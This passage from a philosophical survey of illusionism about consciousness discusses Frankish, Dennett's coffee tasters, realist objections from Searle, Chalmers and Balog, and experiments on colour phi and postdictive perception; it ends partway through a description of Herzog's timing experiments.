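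Even if Balog is right, a stalemate with dualists does not fully answer Frankish. He objects that phenomenal concepts must be concepts of feels. If they were only concepts of some unspecified inner state, nobody would mind learning that the state was physical. Tartaglia rightly makes this objection to versions of the strategy on which phenomenal concepts reveal nothing about what they refer to. Balog's concepts do reveal something, and she holds that grasping a feeling in this way still leaves its underlying nature open. But she explains only why nobody will ever see how a brain state could feel like excitement, not how it does. Frankish concedes that physicalists who can accept this gap can avoid his conclusion. The argument from instability thus shows that conservative realists must leave the gap unexplained, not that their view is inconsistent.

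The philosopher David Papineau, whom both Frankish and Balog cite as a proponent of phenomenal concepts, disagrees with Balog about why people find consciousness puzzling. In his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, he calls the gap between concepts a highly implausible explanation, though he still defends orthodox physicalism. *Against Illusionism* (2016) turns the charge of instability against illusionism, arguing that the view collapses into realism. The paper also argues that illusionism creates a puzzle much like the hard problem, and it defends identifying felt qualities with physical or functional states.

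### Chase and Sanborn

A realist can give up the claim that qualia are private or indescribable and still say that everyone knows what they are, because they are things like the way coffee tastes. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, tried to show that even this everyday idea is confused. Philosophers had held that qualia are impossible to describe, intrinsic, private, and directly apprehensible in consciousness. Dennett thought that no property of experience was special in any of these ways, and he used a series of short stories to make readers doubt what they took for granted.

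Chase and Sanborn have been tasting coffee for Maxwell House for six years, and their job is to keep the flavour constant. Both used to love the coffee, but neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards have not changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind them, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

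They seem to be describing different changes. But Chase could be wrong. The taste might have drifted so slowly that he missed it, while his standards stayed put. Sanborn could be wrong in the opposite way, like an adult who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks tiny. Each might also be partly right. Dennett's argument comes to this:

1. If there are qualia, the taste of the coffee is intrinsic, so it is one thing and the drinker's reaction to it is another.
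2. If there are qualia, the drinker can tell what they are, and whether they have changed, by attending to them.
3. So Chase can tell by attending whether the taste has changed or only his reaction has.
4. He cannot tell.
5. So nothing has the features that qualia are supposed to have.

Outside tests would help up to a point. If Chase fails to recognise the same coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, his claim that it has tasted the same for six years looks weak. Physiologists might find damage in the pathways from Sanborn's taste buds. But Dennett argues that such evidence can't settle the finer cases. He imagines surgeons crossing the connections from Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty. Over time Chase adapts, until he passes every test and insists that sugar tastes sweet again. The old taste may have returned, or sugar may still taste salty to him and his memories of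 sweetness may have changed to match. Even a complete account of how his brain adapted might show only that the change took place where it compares present tastes with remembered ones, not whether the taste itself comes before or after the comparison. Chase can't tell either, since he would be equally sure in both cases.

A realist can object that a question may have an answer nobody can find. The taste either came back or did not, whether or not anyone can tell. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that only testable claims have meaning, but it abandons premise 2, that people apprehend their qualia directly. If people must ask a physiologist whether their own qualia have changed, and the physiologist may not know, then qualia are even less accessible than body temperature, which one can at least check with a thermometer.

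The better objection is that we have direct access only to our present experience. On this view, Chase knows exactly how this mouthful of coffee tastes, but he may be wrong about how a mouthful tasted six years ago, because memory can fail. Dennett expected this objection and asked what follows from knowing how it is with me right now. If nothing follows about whether Chase's story or Sanborn's is true, he thought, the claim is safe only because it is empty, like that of Wittgenstein's man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. This reply is less convincing than the rest of Dennett's argument, because something does follow from knowing how the coffee tastes now. For example, a person can know that it tastes different from the tea in the next cup without remembering 1982.

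The story therefore counts most strongly against a rich notion of qualia, on which they are separable from every reaction and their owner cannot be wrong about them. Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Coffee Tasters*, say the story's target is the coherence of the traditional philosophical conception. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, disputes that everyone holds this conception. He thinks that illusionists generally build dubious features such as irreducibility or indubitability into the idea of consciousness, and then deny that consciousness exists because nothing has those features. He prefers to define consciousness by examples, which leaves its nature open.

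Dennett had already responded to a similarly mild definition from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who suggested that qualia are simply the qualitative or phenomenal features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asked which features those are. Some of his visual states resemble one another in making him think about going to bed, and he can notice this by introspection. If that is not a phenomenal feature, he asked, why not? He suspected that any answer would bring back private, indescribable qualia. Schwitzgebel can decline to answer, because he points to examples and so does not need a definition. But an illusionist can accept every example, as Frankish does with the punch on the nose, and say that the word refers to something else.

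The case of the coffee tasters also bears, in a limited way, on the correspondence claim. Suppose someone pictures a red apple and says it is exactly the shade she pictured yesterday. Dennett's reasoning suggests that a full record of her brain on both days might not settle whether she is right, because it would not separate the shade from her reaction to it. She could still be right or wrong about plainer matters, such as whether she was picturing an apple at all. Dennett allowed that physiologists might find some family of properties in the nervous system that deserved the name "qualia" for their own purposes. But if Chase objected that these were not the qualia he meant, the physiologists' findings would not support his claim.

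## Can consciousness seem to exist without existing?

Chase cannot tell whether his coffee has changed in six years, but he would never accept that he might be tasting nothing at all. Most objections to illusionism start from a similar certainty. Critics argue that an illusion of pain would itself hurt, and so would be what illusionists say does not exist.

### Feeling and judging

Frankish quotes the best-known version of this objection, from the philosopher John Searle in 1997: "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". A straight stick can look bent in water, but Searle thought that a pain cannot differ from the way it seems. Saul Kripke relied on the same idea when he argued against materialism. In his view, if someone could not possibly tell her situation apart from being in pain, she is in pain. Galen Strawson's essay "The Consciousness Deniers"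 (2018) describes a person whom a hypnotist has made to feel intense pain. Strawson argues that the pain is real even though there is no injury, because seeming to feel pain is already being in pain.

The argument comes to this:

1. It seems to people that they have felt pains.
2. If it seems to someone that she has a felt pain, she has one.
3. So people have felt pains.

The word "seems" has two senses, which Beghetto (2023) distinguishes with prefixes in *The Realist Dilemma*. Red "ph-appears" to a person if a felt redness is present to her, and it "e-appears" to her if she is disposed to judge that something red is appearing. The second sense is common in everyday speech. Someone who says it seems that the library closes early on Fridays is reporting what she is inclined to believe, and she need not have any sensation of early closing.

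If "seems" means feeling throughout, premise 2 is trivially true, but premise 1 then means that felt pains exist, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If "seems" means judging throughout, illusionists accept premise 1, but premise 2 then means that nobody who is disposed to judge that she has a felt pain could be mistaken, a large claim that needs its own defence. The argument sounds irresistible because it is easy to hear premise 1 in the judging sense and premise 2 in the feeling sense. Illusionists use both senses to state their own view, which is that it e-appears to people that things ph-appear.

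Realists may answer that a brain could make it seem that there is a greenish feel only by using something greenish, much as a painter needs green paint for a lawn. Frankish disagrees because he thinks causes and functions settle what an introspective representation is about, so it needs no feel of its own, just as the word "green" can be printed in black. Pereboom concedes that the illusion itself seems to have a feel, but treats this as another introspective error. Any resulting regress of illusions about illusions soon ends, because states seem to have feels only when people introspect them, and nobody can introspect their own introspecting for more than a step or two. In his reply to commentators, Frankish agrees that the regress is harmless, though he finds it puzzling that the representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience.

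In another version of the objection, a person who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall retreats to saying that there seems to be one. She can hardly retreat further by saying that there seems to seem to be one, so she appears to have reached something she cannot be wrong about. Frankish accepts that there is no everyday way to correct a sincere and attentive report of this kind. But he follows Dennett in comparing the speaker's authority to that of a novelist, who cannot be wrong about the colour of her heroine's hair because she invents it rather than observes it.

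The objection therefore depends on the claim that anyone who judges that they have a felt pain must have one. Searle's sentence states this claim without giving a reason for it. Beghetto's paper shows what a reason would have to look like. A smoke alarm detects smoke because the smoke causes it to sound. The smoke and the sound are two things, so the alarm can sound without smoke. If a pain and its appearance are one thing, introspection cannot work like that, so realists need some way of being aware of a pain that does not involve detecting it.

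### Acquaintance

Chalmers thinks people are aware of their own consciousness in a way that makes it a datum, something a theory has to explain. Astronomers posited Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they could have dropped it if something else had explained them. But people don't posit a headache to explain why they are rubbing their temples. On Chalmers's view, the headache itself needs explaining, so a theory that leaves it out fails, even if it explains the rubbing well.

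Frankish accepts a weaker version of this. He takes it as a datum that people's reports describe a world containing phenomenal properties. But scientists sometimes revise observation reports in the light of theory, and he sees no reason to exempt reports about one's own mind. To put the headache itself beyond revision, a realist must claim a kind of access that rules out error, which no causal process provides. Chalmers therefore appeals to acquaintance, which involves no process that could go wrong. Frankish replies that thinking and speaking depend on representations, which can be mistaken, so acquaintance cannot make what we think or say about experience certain.

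When someone with a stubbed toe insists that she knows for certain that it hurts, her conviction and her words come from representations in her brain. She would be just as insistent if she had those representations without the acquaintance. Frankish raises a second problem. People are supposedly not acquainted with their own reactions to an experience, yet reactions and associations seem to affect what an experience is like, as they did for the coffee tasters. A realist can say that reactions affect only what people judge about the feel, but then what an experience is like can differ from what the person having it thinks it is like, which Searle said was impossible.

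Dennett used change blindness to make the same point. Suppose that a patch in a flickering picture keeps changing colour and the viewer does not notice. Was her felt colour changing before she noticed? If it was, she can be ignorant of her own phenomenal properties. If it changed only once she noticed, those properties seem to be products of her judgments. If she does not know, it is hard to see what could settle the matter. Realists can accept the first answer fairly easily, since people miss many things that they are not attending to. But they then have to limit their claims of certainty to experiences that people are attending to.

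Balog tries to ground the certainty that experience exists in thought itself. She asks the illusionist to state his view in the first person as "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience. This sounds absurd, and in Balog's view the more careful "I am aware of what appears to be q" does not help, because the thinker gives that phrase its meaning by attending to q itself. She treats this as a case of Descartes's Cogito, in which someone who wonders whether he is thinking thereby shows that he is. An illusionist can reply that his view contains no contradiction when stated in terms of neurons and functions. Balog agrees, but points out that "water is not H2O" contains no obvious contradiction either, yet is false because it amounts to saying that water is not water.

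The Cogito guarantees that some thought is occurring, and illusionists accept thoughts. Balog needs the further claim that a thought about anger contains the feeling of anger. If that is true, illusionism is false. But philosophers who doubt it will also doubt that the neural sentence and the absurd-sounding one express the same proposition, so the comparison with water gives them no new reason to change their minds.

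Some realists hold that acquaintance is not a form of thought at all. Matt Duncan, whose work Beghetto discusses, holds that it gives people knowledge of a thing, as opposed to knowledge that something is the case, and that false beliefs cannot disturb this knowledge. But if acquaintance is so separate from belief that mistaken beliefs cannot affect it, it is unclear how acquaintance could show anyone that the belief in phenomenal properties is correct. Anna Giustina proposes instead that people have a "primitive introspection" that supplies infallible knowledge of how their experiences appear. Beghetto argues that Giustina must understand infallibility either in a way that leaves illusionism a coherent possibility or in a way that makes it doubtful that primitive introspection yields infallible knowledge.

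A realist could also drop the claim to infallibility. The philosopher Philip Goff points out that scientists are not certain of most of their data. Frankish agrees, and says that illusionists are happy to argue on those terms, because a good theory can override data that are open to question. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange between Frankish and the writer Tom Clark, gives an example of this argument. Clark holds that experience has qualities before anybody theorises about it, and that red differs from blue even in a dream, where no coloured object is present. Frankish replies that what people have before any inquiry is a belief in such qualities, and that the belief may be false. Clark finds it hard to see why people would have an ordinary notion of quality if nothing like a quality had ever appeared to them. Once the realist no longer claims certainty, the dispute is about which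 theory better explains the belief.

### Moore's hands

Chalmers modelled his appeal to obviousness on a proof that Moore gave in 1939. Moore held up one hand, then the other, and concluded that external things exist. Chalmers's version also has two premises:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is correct, no one feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

This argument requires only that people be surer of their pains than of the case against them, not that they be infallible. Suppose a woman is 99.9 per cent sure (an invented figure) that she has had a felt pain, and an illusionist's premises together entail that nobody ever has. If her opinions are consistent, she can be at most 0.1 per cent confident that all the premises are true. She can reasonably reject the illusionist's argument without knowing which premise is wrong, as people do with clever proofs that nothing moves.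 Whether she is entitled to be 99.9 per cent sure remains an open question.

Loginov (2024) reports in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* that Kammerer thinks Moore's method works against philosophical theories but not against scientific ones. Nobody can refute relativity by insisting that two distant events obviously happened at the same moment, or show by looking that the Sun is the size of the Moon. Kammerer considers the case for illusionism partly scientific, so he thinks realists need an extra-strong certainty, which he calls "super-Moorean". The illusionist then offers to explain why people would feel so certain whether or not they were right. The realist can claim to be equally certain about that certainty, and the illusionist can offer to explain this too. Kammerer argues that after enough rounds the realist's claim is no longer common sense, and she has to defend it with a theory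 such as acquaintance, which begs the question against illusionism.

Loginov doubts that the case for illusionism is scientific in the way that Galileo's and Einstein's work was, because they made predictions that observers later confirmed and illusionists have done nothing comparable. He also thinks an illusionist should concede the first premise, since people know by introspection, and not by inference from a theory, that they are in pain.

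Loginov's own reply concerns the second premise. Moore needed to assume that things like hands can exist when nobody perceives them, which everyone believes. Loginov, for example, puts a kettle on the stove, goes to another room to write, and takes it for granted that the water will boil. Chalmers needs to assume that if there is pain, there is a "what-it-is-likeness" of pain. He regards this as true almost by definition. Loginov denies that it is even common sense, and he reports that philosophy students take some time to learn how to use the term. When a doctor asks what a pain feels like, the patient might say that it is like something pricking him from the inside. An illusionist can accept this, since it compares the pain with a familiar kind of event. A realist can therefore either describe pain in ordinary words, which an illusionist can interpret in terms of causes and functions, or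 say in a special tone of voice that it feels like *this*, which is no longer an ordinary use of ordinary language.

Loginov's test for common sense is too strict. He argues that the assumption about pain is not common sense because every everyday example of it has an illusionist interpretation. But the kettle example also has unusual interpretations. An idealist can say that God perceives the kettle, or that calling it real only means that one would find it on going back. Loginov replies that God is superfluous here, and that the second interpretation does not capture what he believes when he leaves the kitchen. A realist can likewise grant that the patient's words have a functional interpretation but deny that it captures what the patient believes when he is hurting. Whether she is right depends on what ordinary people believe, and Loginov himself says that philosophers would need linguists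 to find that out. So he has shown that Chalmers cannot take the second premise for granted, but not that it is false. He also deliberately leaves acquaintance aside, so a realist who relies on it can ignore his argument.

### Who is fooled

An illusion has to fool someone, and if that someone watches an inner show, the Cartesian theatre returns. Illusionists answer that the whole person is fooled and no smaller spectator is needed, as the argument from the observer's observer suggested. On this view, the number of subjects fooled in one head is an empirical question.

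Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, to treat some patients. These patients can then behave as if each hemisphere had its own mind. Both hemispheres show the ordinary signs of consciousness, so illusionism implies that both can introspect and are subject to the illusion. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga reviewed the experiments in a commentary on Frankish's paper and tentatively concluded that this is so. They suggested that even an intact brain may host several "modular illusions" with different characteristics. Frankish welcomes the idea. He thinks a believer in acquaintance would struggle to count the subjects objectively, whereas an illusionist can look for systems that represent their own activity and use those representations to guide it.

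The evidence from these patients does not favour illusionism over realism, since a realist can also believe in two streams of experience. It does remove one source of the objection, the idea that there must be a single inner spectator. The objection still relies on the premise that being fooled means witnessing something, but a counterfeit coin can fool a vending machine, which witnesses nothing. Critics will say that pain does not fool people in the way the coin fools the machine, but their reason is that pain is felt, so this objection is no stronger than the one about seeming.

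### A quality that nothing has

Brains can represent dragons because people can build the idea of a dragon from real things, such as lizards, wings and fire. Felt redness doesn't seem to have parts like these. The philosopher Joseph Levine asked how people's ideas of their experiences could be so rich and specific if no felt qualities existed. In his view, a felt quality is present in the thought about it.

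Balog argues that illusionists face a dilemma. If concepts such as felt redness refer to real properties that nothing has, it would be a miracle that people can refer so directly to so many of them. If the concepts refer to nothing, introspective judgments are "meaningless mental junk", which they plainly do not seem to be.

Frankish admits that he cannot rely on theories that say a representation is about whatever causes it in the right way, because felt redness has never caused anything if it does not exist. He first suggests that a phenomenal concept gets its content from its role in the mind. The concept of felt redness might be about felt redness because of its connections to the sensory states that tomatoes and blood produce, to the concepts of felt orange and felt green, and to the accompanying reactions. Balog calls this "little more than hand-waving". It does seem incomplete, because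 a concept with these connections could equally be about an ordinary physical property of brain states. Something in the connections has to make it about a quality that no brain state has.

His second suggestion, the hybrid account already used against Balog's yogis, does better on this point. People combine an ability to recognise their sensory states with a general concept of inner qualities, which they might be born with, work out themselves or pick up from others. The concept of a particular felt red would then be the concept of *this kind* of phenomenal property. Frankish compares this with a credulous guest at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm". She may reliably pick out a particular sort of cheesecloth, but there is no ectoplasm, so her phrase refers to nothing. On this account, the richness comes from real differences among sensory states, and the mistake comes from the general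 concept.

The hybrid view also helps with an objection from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. He argues that beliefs are too coarse to make up the illusion, because people can experience far more shades than they have beliefs about. On the hybrid view, sensory representations supply the fine detail, and illusionists have never denied that these exist.

Balog would object that phenomenal concepts are simple and direct, and so cannot have a general part and a recognitional part. Frankish thinks this simplicity is only apparent. He mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing. Their concept of pain may lack an emotional component that other people have in theirs without noticing. This gives some reason to think that the concept of pain has parts, but it helps much less with red. The philosopher Georges Rey, himself an illusionist, admits that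 some aspects of colour experience seem deeply resistant to the approach. Frankish points out that realists are not much better placed. Being causally connected to a phenomenal property would not by itself explain why people conceive of it so richly, and nobody has explained how acquaintance works. He calls his own proposals hand-waving too, though in the direction of a coherent research programme. The content objection is the most serious of the five because illusionists need a theory to answer it and so far have only sketches of one.

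### What are illusionists denying?

Illusionists and realists may now mean different things by "phenomenal consciousness". Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, describes illusionists as trying to avoid two kinds of definition. A loaded definition makes phenomenal consciousness something that physical science could not accommodate. This makes the denial attractive, but realists can protest that they never believed in any such thing. An innocent definition carries no theory, so realists accept it, but denying that anyone is conscious in this sense seems absurd.

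Schwitzgebel's definition is the clearest innocent one. He lists uncontroversial examples of conscious states and uncontroversial non-examples. The sting of a cut might be an example, and the clotting of the blood a non-example. Phenomenal consciousness is then the "most folk-psychologically obvious thing or feature" that all the examples have and all the non-examples lack. Martine Nida-Rümelin similarly points to cases such as suffering pain and feeling sad, and then to whatever feature they share, without assuming anything about its nature.

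Frankish agrees that the examples are real and have something in common, but he thinks the common feature is a set of properties that dispose people to judge that their experiences have felt qualities. He praises Schwitzgebel for giving both sides a neutral description of what they are trying to explain. But he had asked for a notion that an illusionist would have to reject and a physicalist could still accept, and he denies that Schwitzgebel's is one.

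Critics regard such agreement as a dodge. IAI's *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness* repeats Strawson's charge of a verbal trick, which he called "looking-glassing". On this account, illusionists use "consciousness" to mean felt experience when they claim to have avoided the hard problem, but to mean something else when an opponent objects that their argument presupposes felt experience. The charge would be fair against anyone who switched senses without saying so, but Frankish states which sense he is using, so his critics need to show that it is the wrong one. Some also object on moral grounds because, Frankish reports, they take illusionists to be denying consciousness itself.

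Kammerer advises illusionists to accept the innocent definition of consciousness but deny that anything satisfies it. He thinks the concept it captures seems free of theoretical assumptions but actually contains them. Rey's comparison between talk of consciousness and talk of the sky, though made for another purpose, helps explain this. A child can learn the word "sky" by pointing, with no theory, and still come to think of a blue surface overhead. If that idea is part of what she means by "sky", an astronomer who denies that any such surface exists is contradicting her, not changing the subject.

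This avoids both problems only if the concept really carries the hidden commitments. Frankish thinks people acquire it through a "phenomenality language game", in which they attend to how coffee smells, ask where the colour of an after-image is, and imagine that other people's colours might be swapped. Children invent some of these moves themselves. Schwitzgebel can reply that anyone may learn the game and then set its conclusions aside, and that the examples will still have their obvious shared feature. In *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) draw a related distinction between "inscrutable" concepts of conscious states, which block any informative explanation in other terms, and "scrutable" ones, which allow it. If people's ordinary concept is scrutable, illusionists have misdescribed what realists believe in.

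Kammerer also warns against redefining "phenomenal consciousness" as whatever physical property is there and calling the result realism. Walter Veit's *What is consciousness?* recommends something close to this. Veit accuses Frankish of letting Cartesians set the terms of the debate, and argues that words change their meanings as evidence comes in. Biologists kept the word "life" when they gave up the vital force, so we could keep "qualia" too. But most people who called a horse alive had no view about vital forces. If most people who say that a pain is felt do have a view about an inner quality, keeping the word would hide a correction that the illusionist wants them to notice.

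### Qualia quietism

Pete Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, thinks that both sides are arguing about a word with too little content. Nobody defines "phenomenal" in independent terms. Philosophers explain it as "qualitative", "qualitative" as "feely", "feely" as "what-it's-like", and "what-it's-like" as "phenomenal". When a pop singer claims to know what it's like to fall in love, Mandik doesn't think the singer is referring to a peculiar kind of property.

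A realist can at least try to escape the circle by telling people to look inward and attend to properties like *that*. An illusionist believes there is nothing there to point to. Mandik distinguishes his challenge from Levine's question about how a brain could represent felt qualities. A theory of content explains how a brain state comes to represent cows and not horses. Mandik's simpler question is what the illusory representations represent.

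Frankish does say that they represent properties that are simple, intrinsic and apparently magical. Mandik separately replies that an illusion must be systematic. Anyone who sees the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines have arrowheads pointing opposite ways, is likely to see one line as longer, and most people who hear the Monty Hall puzzle, about whether to switch doors in a game show, get it wrong. But when Mandik sees green, his experience doesn't strike him as breaking any law of nature, and he doubts that it strikes other people that way unless they have studied philosophy. If only a few philosophers hold this belief, it may be odd without being systematic enough to be an illusion.

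Mandik considers calling his position meta-illusionism, the view that nobody has the illusion Frankish describes. He prefers qualia quietism, the view that terms like "qualia" mean too little for it to be informative to say that such things do or don't exist.

Frankish answers the point about systematic error well. People may need to reflect a little before they judge that experience is inexplicable, just as the Monty Hall puzzle fools only people who already have some grasp of probability. His answer to the charge of emptiness is less complete. He argues that the language game gives the word some content, though perhaps not coherent content, and that incoherent ideas can still be worth denying. But if the content comes mainly from the game, the illusion looks more like a widespread theoretical mistake than a perceptual illusion like the Müller-Lyer figure. Frankish can accept this, because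 he thinks "illusion" covers two things: a simplified picture that introspection constantly produces, and a judgment that people make about it when they reflect. Mandik's argument counts against treating the judgment as universal, but it does not affect the simplified picture. Frankish also compares quietism to a Bob Newhart sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice to a patient is to stop it, and complains that it offers no help to anyone who finds consciousness puzzling.

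### Does the denial undermine itself?

Tartaglia, who argues that physics rests on conscious experience, considers the reply that introspection gets some things right, such as the shape of an apple, and only the felt colour wrong. He answers that, on the illusionist's view, the shape a person finds in her experience is the shape of something illusory, so she has no reason to think it matches the apple. She could decide which parts of her experience to trust only by consulting physics, but her knowledge of physics was supposed to come from experience. Saying that evolution built the illusion doesn't help either, because evolution favours creatures that survive, whether or not they see things as they are.

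Frankish replies that natural selection tied perceptual states to features of the world, and that a concept can track something reliably while misdescribing it. For example, the best way to find out whether an object is one of Gregory's trick sculptures is to see whether it looks like an impossible triangle, even though the sculptures aren't impossible triangles.

The history of science supports him on this. Astronomers worked out that the Earth turns from records of a sky that appears to turn around it. They rejected that appearance but kept the recorded positions as evidence. Tartaglia's own solution is that experiences belong to a reality beyond the physical world, about which nobody can say anything substantive. This protects physics but, as Frankish objects, explains nothing about consciousness.

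Balog worries that if people can be wrong about whether they are feeling anything, they might also be wrong about what they are thinking, and then nobody could rely on any argument, including the argument for illusionism. She allows that an illusionist can limit his doubts to feelings, but says he must then explain why he treats thoughts differently. Frankish can partly explain this. Phenomenal properties are anomalous and thoughts are not, so he has a reason to distrust introspection about feelings that doesn't apply to thoughts.

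Some philosophers have gone further than illusionism and denied that people have any mental states with content, including beliefs. Lynne Rudder Baker and Paul Boghossian both raised the worry that this view refutes itself. A simple version of the worry runs:

1. Nobody has any mental state with content.
2. Judging that something is true is a mental state with content.
3. So nobody judges that premise 1 is true, including the philosopher who puts it forward.

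The conclusion does not contradict premise 1. "Everyone in this house is asleep" can be true even if nobody in the house can judge that it is. Likewise, the denial might be true even if nobody can judge it true. But someone arguing for it would need to describe what she is doing as something other than judging it true.

*Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, a draft by Parent (2022), describes how someone could deny that beliefs exist without having to believe the denial. A person "upholds" a sentence if she is disposed to utter it under normal conditions, meaning the conditions that explain why speakers keep using it. Hearers can infer from an utterance of "a cat is on the mat" that there is a cat on the mat, much as people can infer the temperature from a thermometer without crediting it with beliefs. On this account, calling a sentence true adds nothing to affirming it, and someone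 can uphold the denial of all beliefs without believing it. Parent, who is agnostic about the view, also answers Descartes's remark that anyone who doubts "I doubt" makes it true. Parent replies that this shows only that nobody can rationally doubt the sentence, which a philosopher who thinks that nobody literally doubts anything already accepts.

Parent's proposal shows that the denial is not a contradiction. On this proposal, giving reasons means producing sentences that cause other sentences, by rules that don't depend on meaning. This is not absurd, since computers prove theorems this way. The drawback is that a philosopher who accepts it can no longer say that her opponents ought to believe her.

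Frankish does not need any of this, because he accepts beliefs and representations and uses them to explain the illusion. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, on whom Parent draws, denies that thoughts are about anything but accepts felt sensations, which he thinks cause people to say, falsely, that it appears to them that they are sitting by a fire. Each explains people's mistake with something the other rejects. Someone who rejected both felt qualities and representations could still say that brains cause false utterances about an inner life, but could not say that those utterances express a mistaken impression. Someone can doubt the correspondence claim without taking that position, because a brain could represent fires and coffee cups without containing any state that matches what people say about their mental images.

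## Experiments on the timing and detail of perception

The philosophical arguments against a mental theatre are mostly about its supposed viewer, who would need another viewer inside her, while the experiments are about what she would see. If perceptions came together on an inner stage, each would appear there at a particular moment, and we would expect people to know roughly how much was on display. Psychologists have found problems with both predictions, although someone who believes in the theatre can accommodate more of their results than Dennett thought.

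### A spot that changes colour

If two small spots of light flash in quick succession, up to about four degrees apart (roughly two thumb-widths at arm's length), people see a single moving spot. Psychologists call this apparent motion phi. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau ran the experiment and published it in 1976. The spot seemed to start in the first colour and switch abruptly to the second midway, rather than pass gradually through the colours in between or appear as two separate flashes.

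If the left spot is red and the right spot is green, the viewer cannot know that the green spot is coming until it flashes. But she says that the moving spot turned green before it reached the right-hand position. So her brain must register the green flash before it produces whatever leads her to report an earlier change of colour.

Dennett named two explanations. In the Orwellian one, named after the rewriting of old newspapers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the viewer first experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. A false memory of movement replaces this experience almost at once, and she sincerely reports the false memory. In the Stalinesque one, named after Stalin's show trials, she never experiences two stationary spots. Her brain holds the red spot back until the green one arrives, adds the movement and the change of colour, and only then produces a single, misleading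 experience.

Over longer periods, staging a false event is plainly different from forging the records of a real one. *Reporting dream experience*, a paper on whether to trust what people say about their dreams, quotes Dennett's view that over a fraction of a second the question of which happened "loses its force". In *Consciousness Explained* he considered asking people to press a button as soon as they see red. He expected them to press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed. That seems to favour the Orwellian account, because people appear to react to the red spot before any editing could happen. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can reply that unconscious processing triggered the button press and the experience came later. Dennett concluded that the two sides have nothing left to disagree about, because they can agree about every event in the brain and about what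 the viewer will say and believe.

Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, traced the puzzle to a view they called Cartesian materialism. People who hold it have given up Descartes's immaterial soul but still imagine a central place in the brain where "it all comes together", and where the order of arrival fixes the order of experience. Ernst Pöppel's work on sight and sound illustrates the problem. The brain processes sounds faster than sights, by 30 to 40 milliseconds in button-press tests, and sound takes about that long to travel ten metres. Light and sound from ten metres away should therefore register at the same time. But Pöppel timed button presses. If a sight reaches one part of the brain before a sound does, and the sound reaches another part first, it is not obvious which order determines what the person experiences first.

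In Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative, the multiple drafts model, different parts of the visual system register that a coloured spot has appeared, then its shape, colour and motion, at slightly different times. None of them has to pass its result on to an inner audience. At any moment, the brain holds several partial and conflicting accounts of what happened, and processes throughout the brain keep revising them. Each revision happens at a definite time and place, but that is not the time of the event it describes, just as a letter written on Friday can describe Monday, and describe it wrongly. After registering the green flash, the brain can therefore form the judgment that the spot changed colour halfway across. Questions put to the viewer at different times may draw on different drafts, and Dennett and Kinsbourne denied that any draft is the true record of her stream of consciousness.

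In his 1992 commentary on this paper, "Begging the Question against Phenomenal Consciousness", the philosopher Ned Block objected that Dennett and Kinsbourne's conclusion follows only if one already assumes that an experience is nothing more than its effects on memory, speech and behaviour. If an experience can occur without those effects, then the viewer either did or did not briefly experience two stationary spots, even if neither she nor anyone else can find out. A realist can add that scientists may eventually find out, by learning which brain activity accompanies experience in clear cases and then looking for it in this one. This objection seems right as far as it goes. Colour phi shows that reports can't decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts, but the claim that nothing could decide between them depends on Dennett's view of what experience is, which realists dispute.

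It is also unclear how many people see the colour change at all. In the blog discussion *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, Eric Thomson describes trying a demonstration. He saw a red dot, then a green dot, with a sense of movement, but he only inferred that the dot had changed colour on the way. He complained that nobody had tested whether people can tell colour phi from a dot that really moves and changes colour. If many viewers only infer the change, there is less of a puzzle about how the brain could produce that experience too early.

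In a later study, *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) used a computer simulation to explore how a brain might produce the effect. They built networks of 200 simple artificial neurons with random connections. Each network had inputs for three positions and two colours, and they trained its output layer to name the position and colour of one spot at a time. The training included no direct jumps from left to right with a change of colour. When they flashed red on the left and, very soon afterwards, blue on the right, 1,867 of 100,000 networks briefly signalled a blue spot in the middle before signalling anything on the right. Keuninckx and Cleeremans suggest that the colour signal reached its threshold sooner than the position signal did.

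The simulation makes it more plausible that colour phi is a side effect of ordinary processing and needs no editor. It can't settle the dispute about the theatre, because Keuninckx and Cleeremans count a spot as perceived when an output crosses a threshold. In their networks, the order of arrival at the output layer is therefore the order of perception by definition. They themselves call that layer the Cartesian theatre. They also argue that some activity in the brain must reflect what a person finally perceives, however odd it is. Dennett and Kinsbourne could accept this, as long as nobody infers the order of the experience from the timing of the activity.

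### Reaching back half a second

In most known cases where a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one, the two events occur within 100 to 200 milliseconds of each other, according to the review *Postdiction* (2014). Researchers in Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne have found effects that last more than twice as long.

In the task used by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, a vertical line flashes at the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, so that two streams of lines seem to move apart. If the lower half of the central line sits slightly to the left of the upper half, observers see the same leftward shift all along the stream, although the other lines are straight. If a later line has a shift to the right, the two shifts cancel out. The researchers explained this to ten observers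 and asked them to report only the shift in the central line. None could do so when the opposite shift came 290 milliseconds later, and about half could at 450 milliseconds. At 570 milliseconds the shifts no longer combined.

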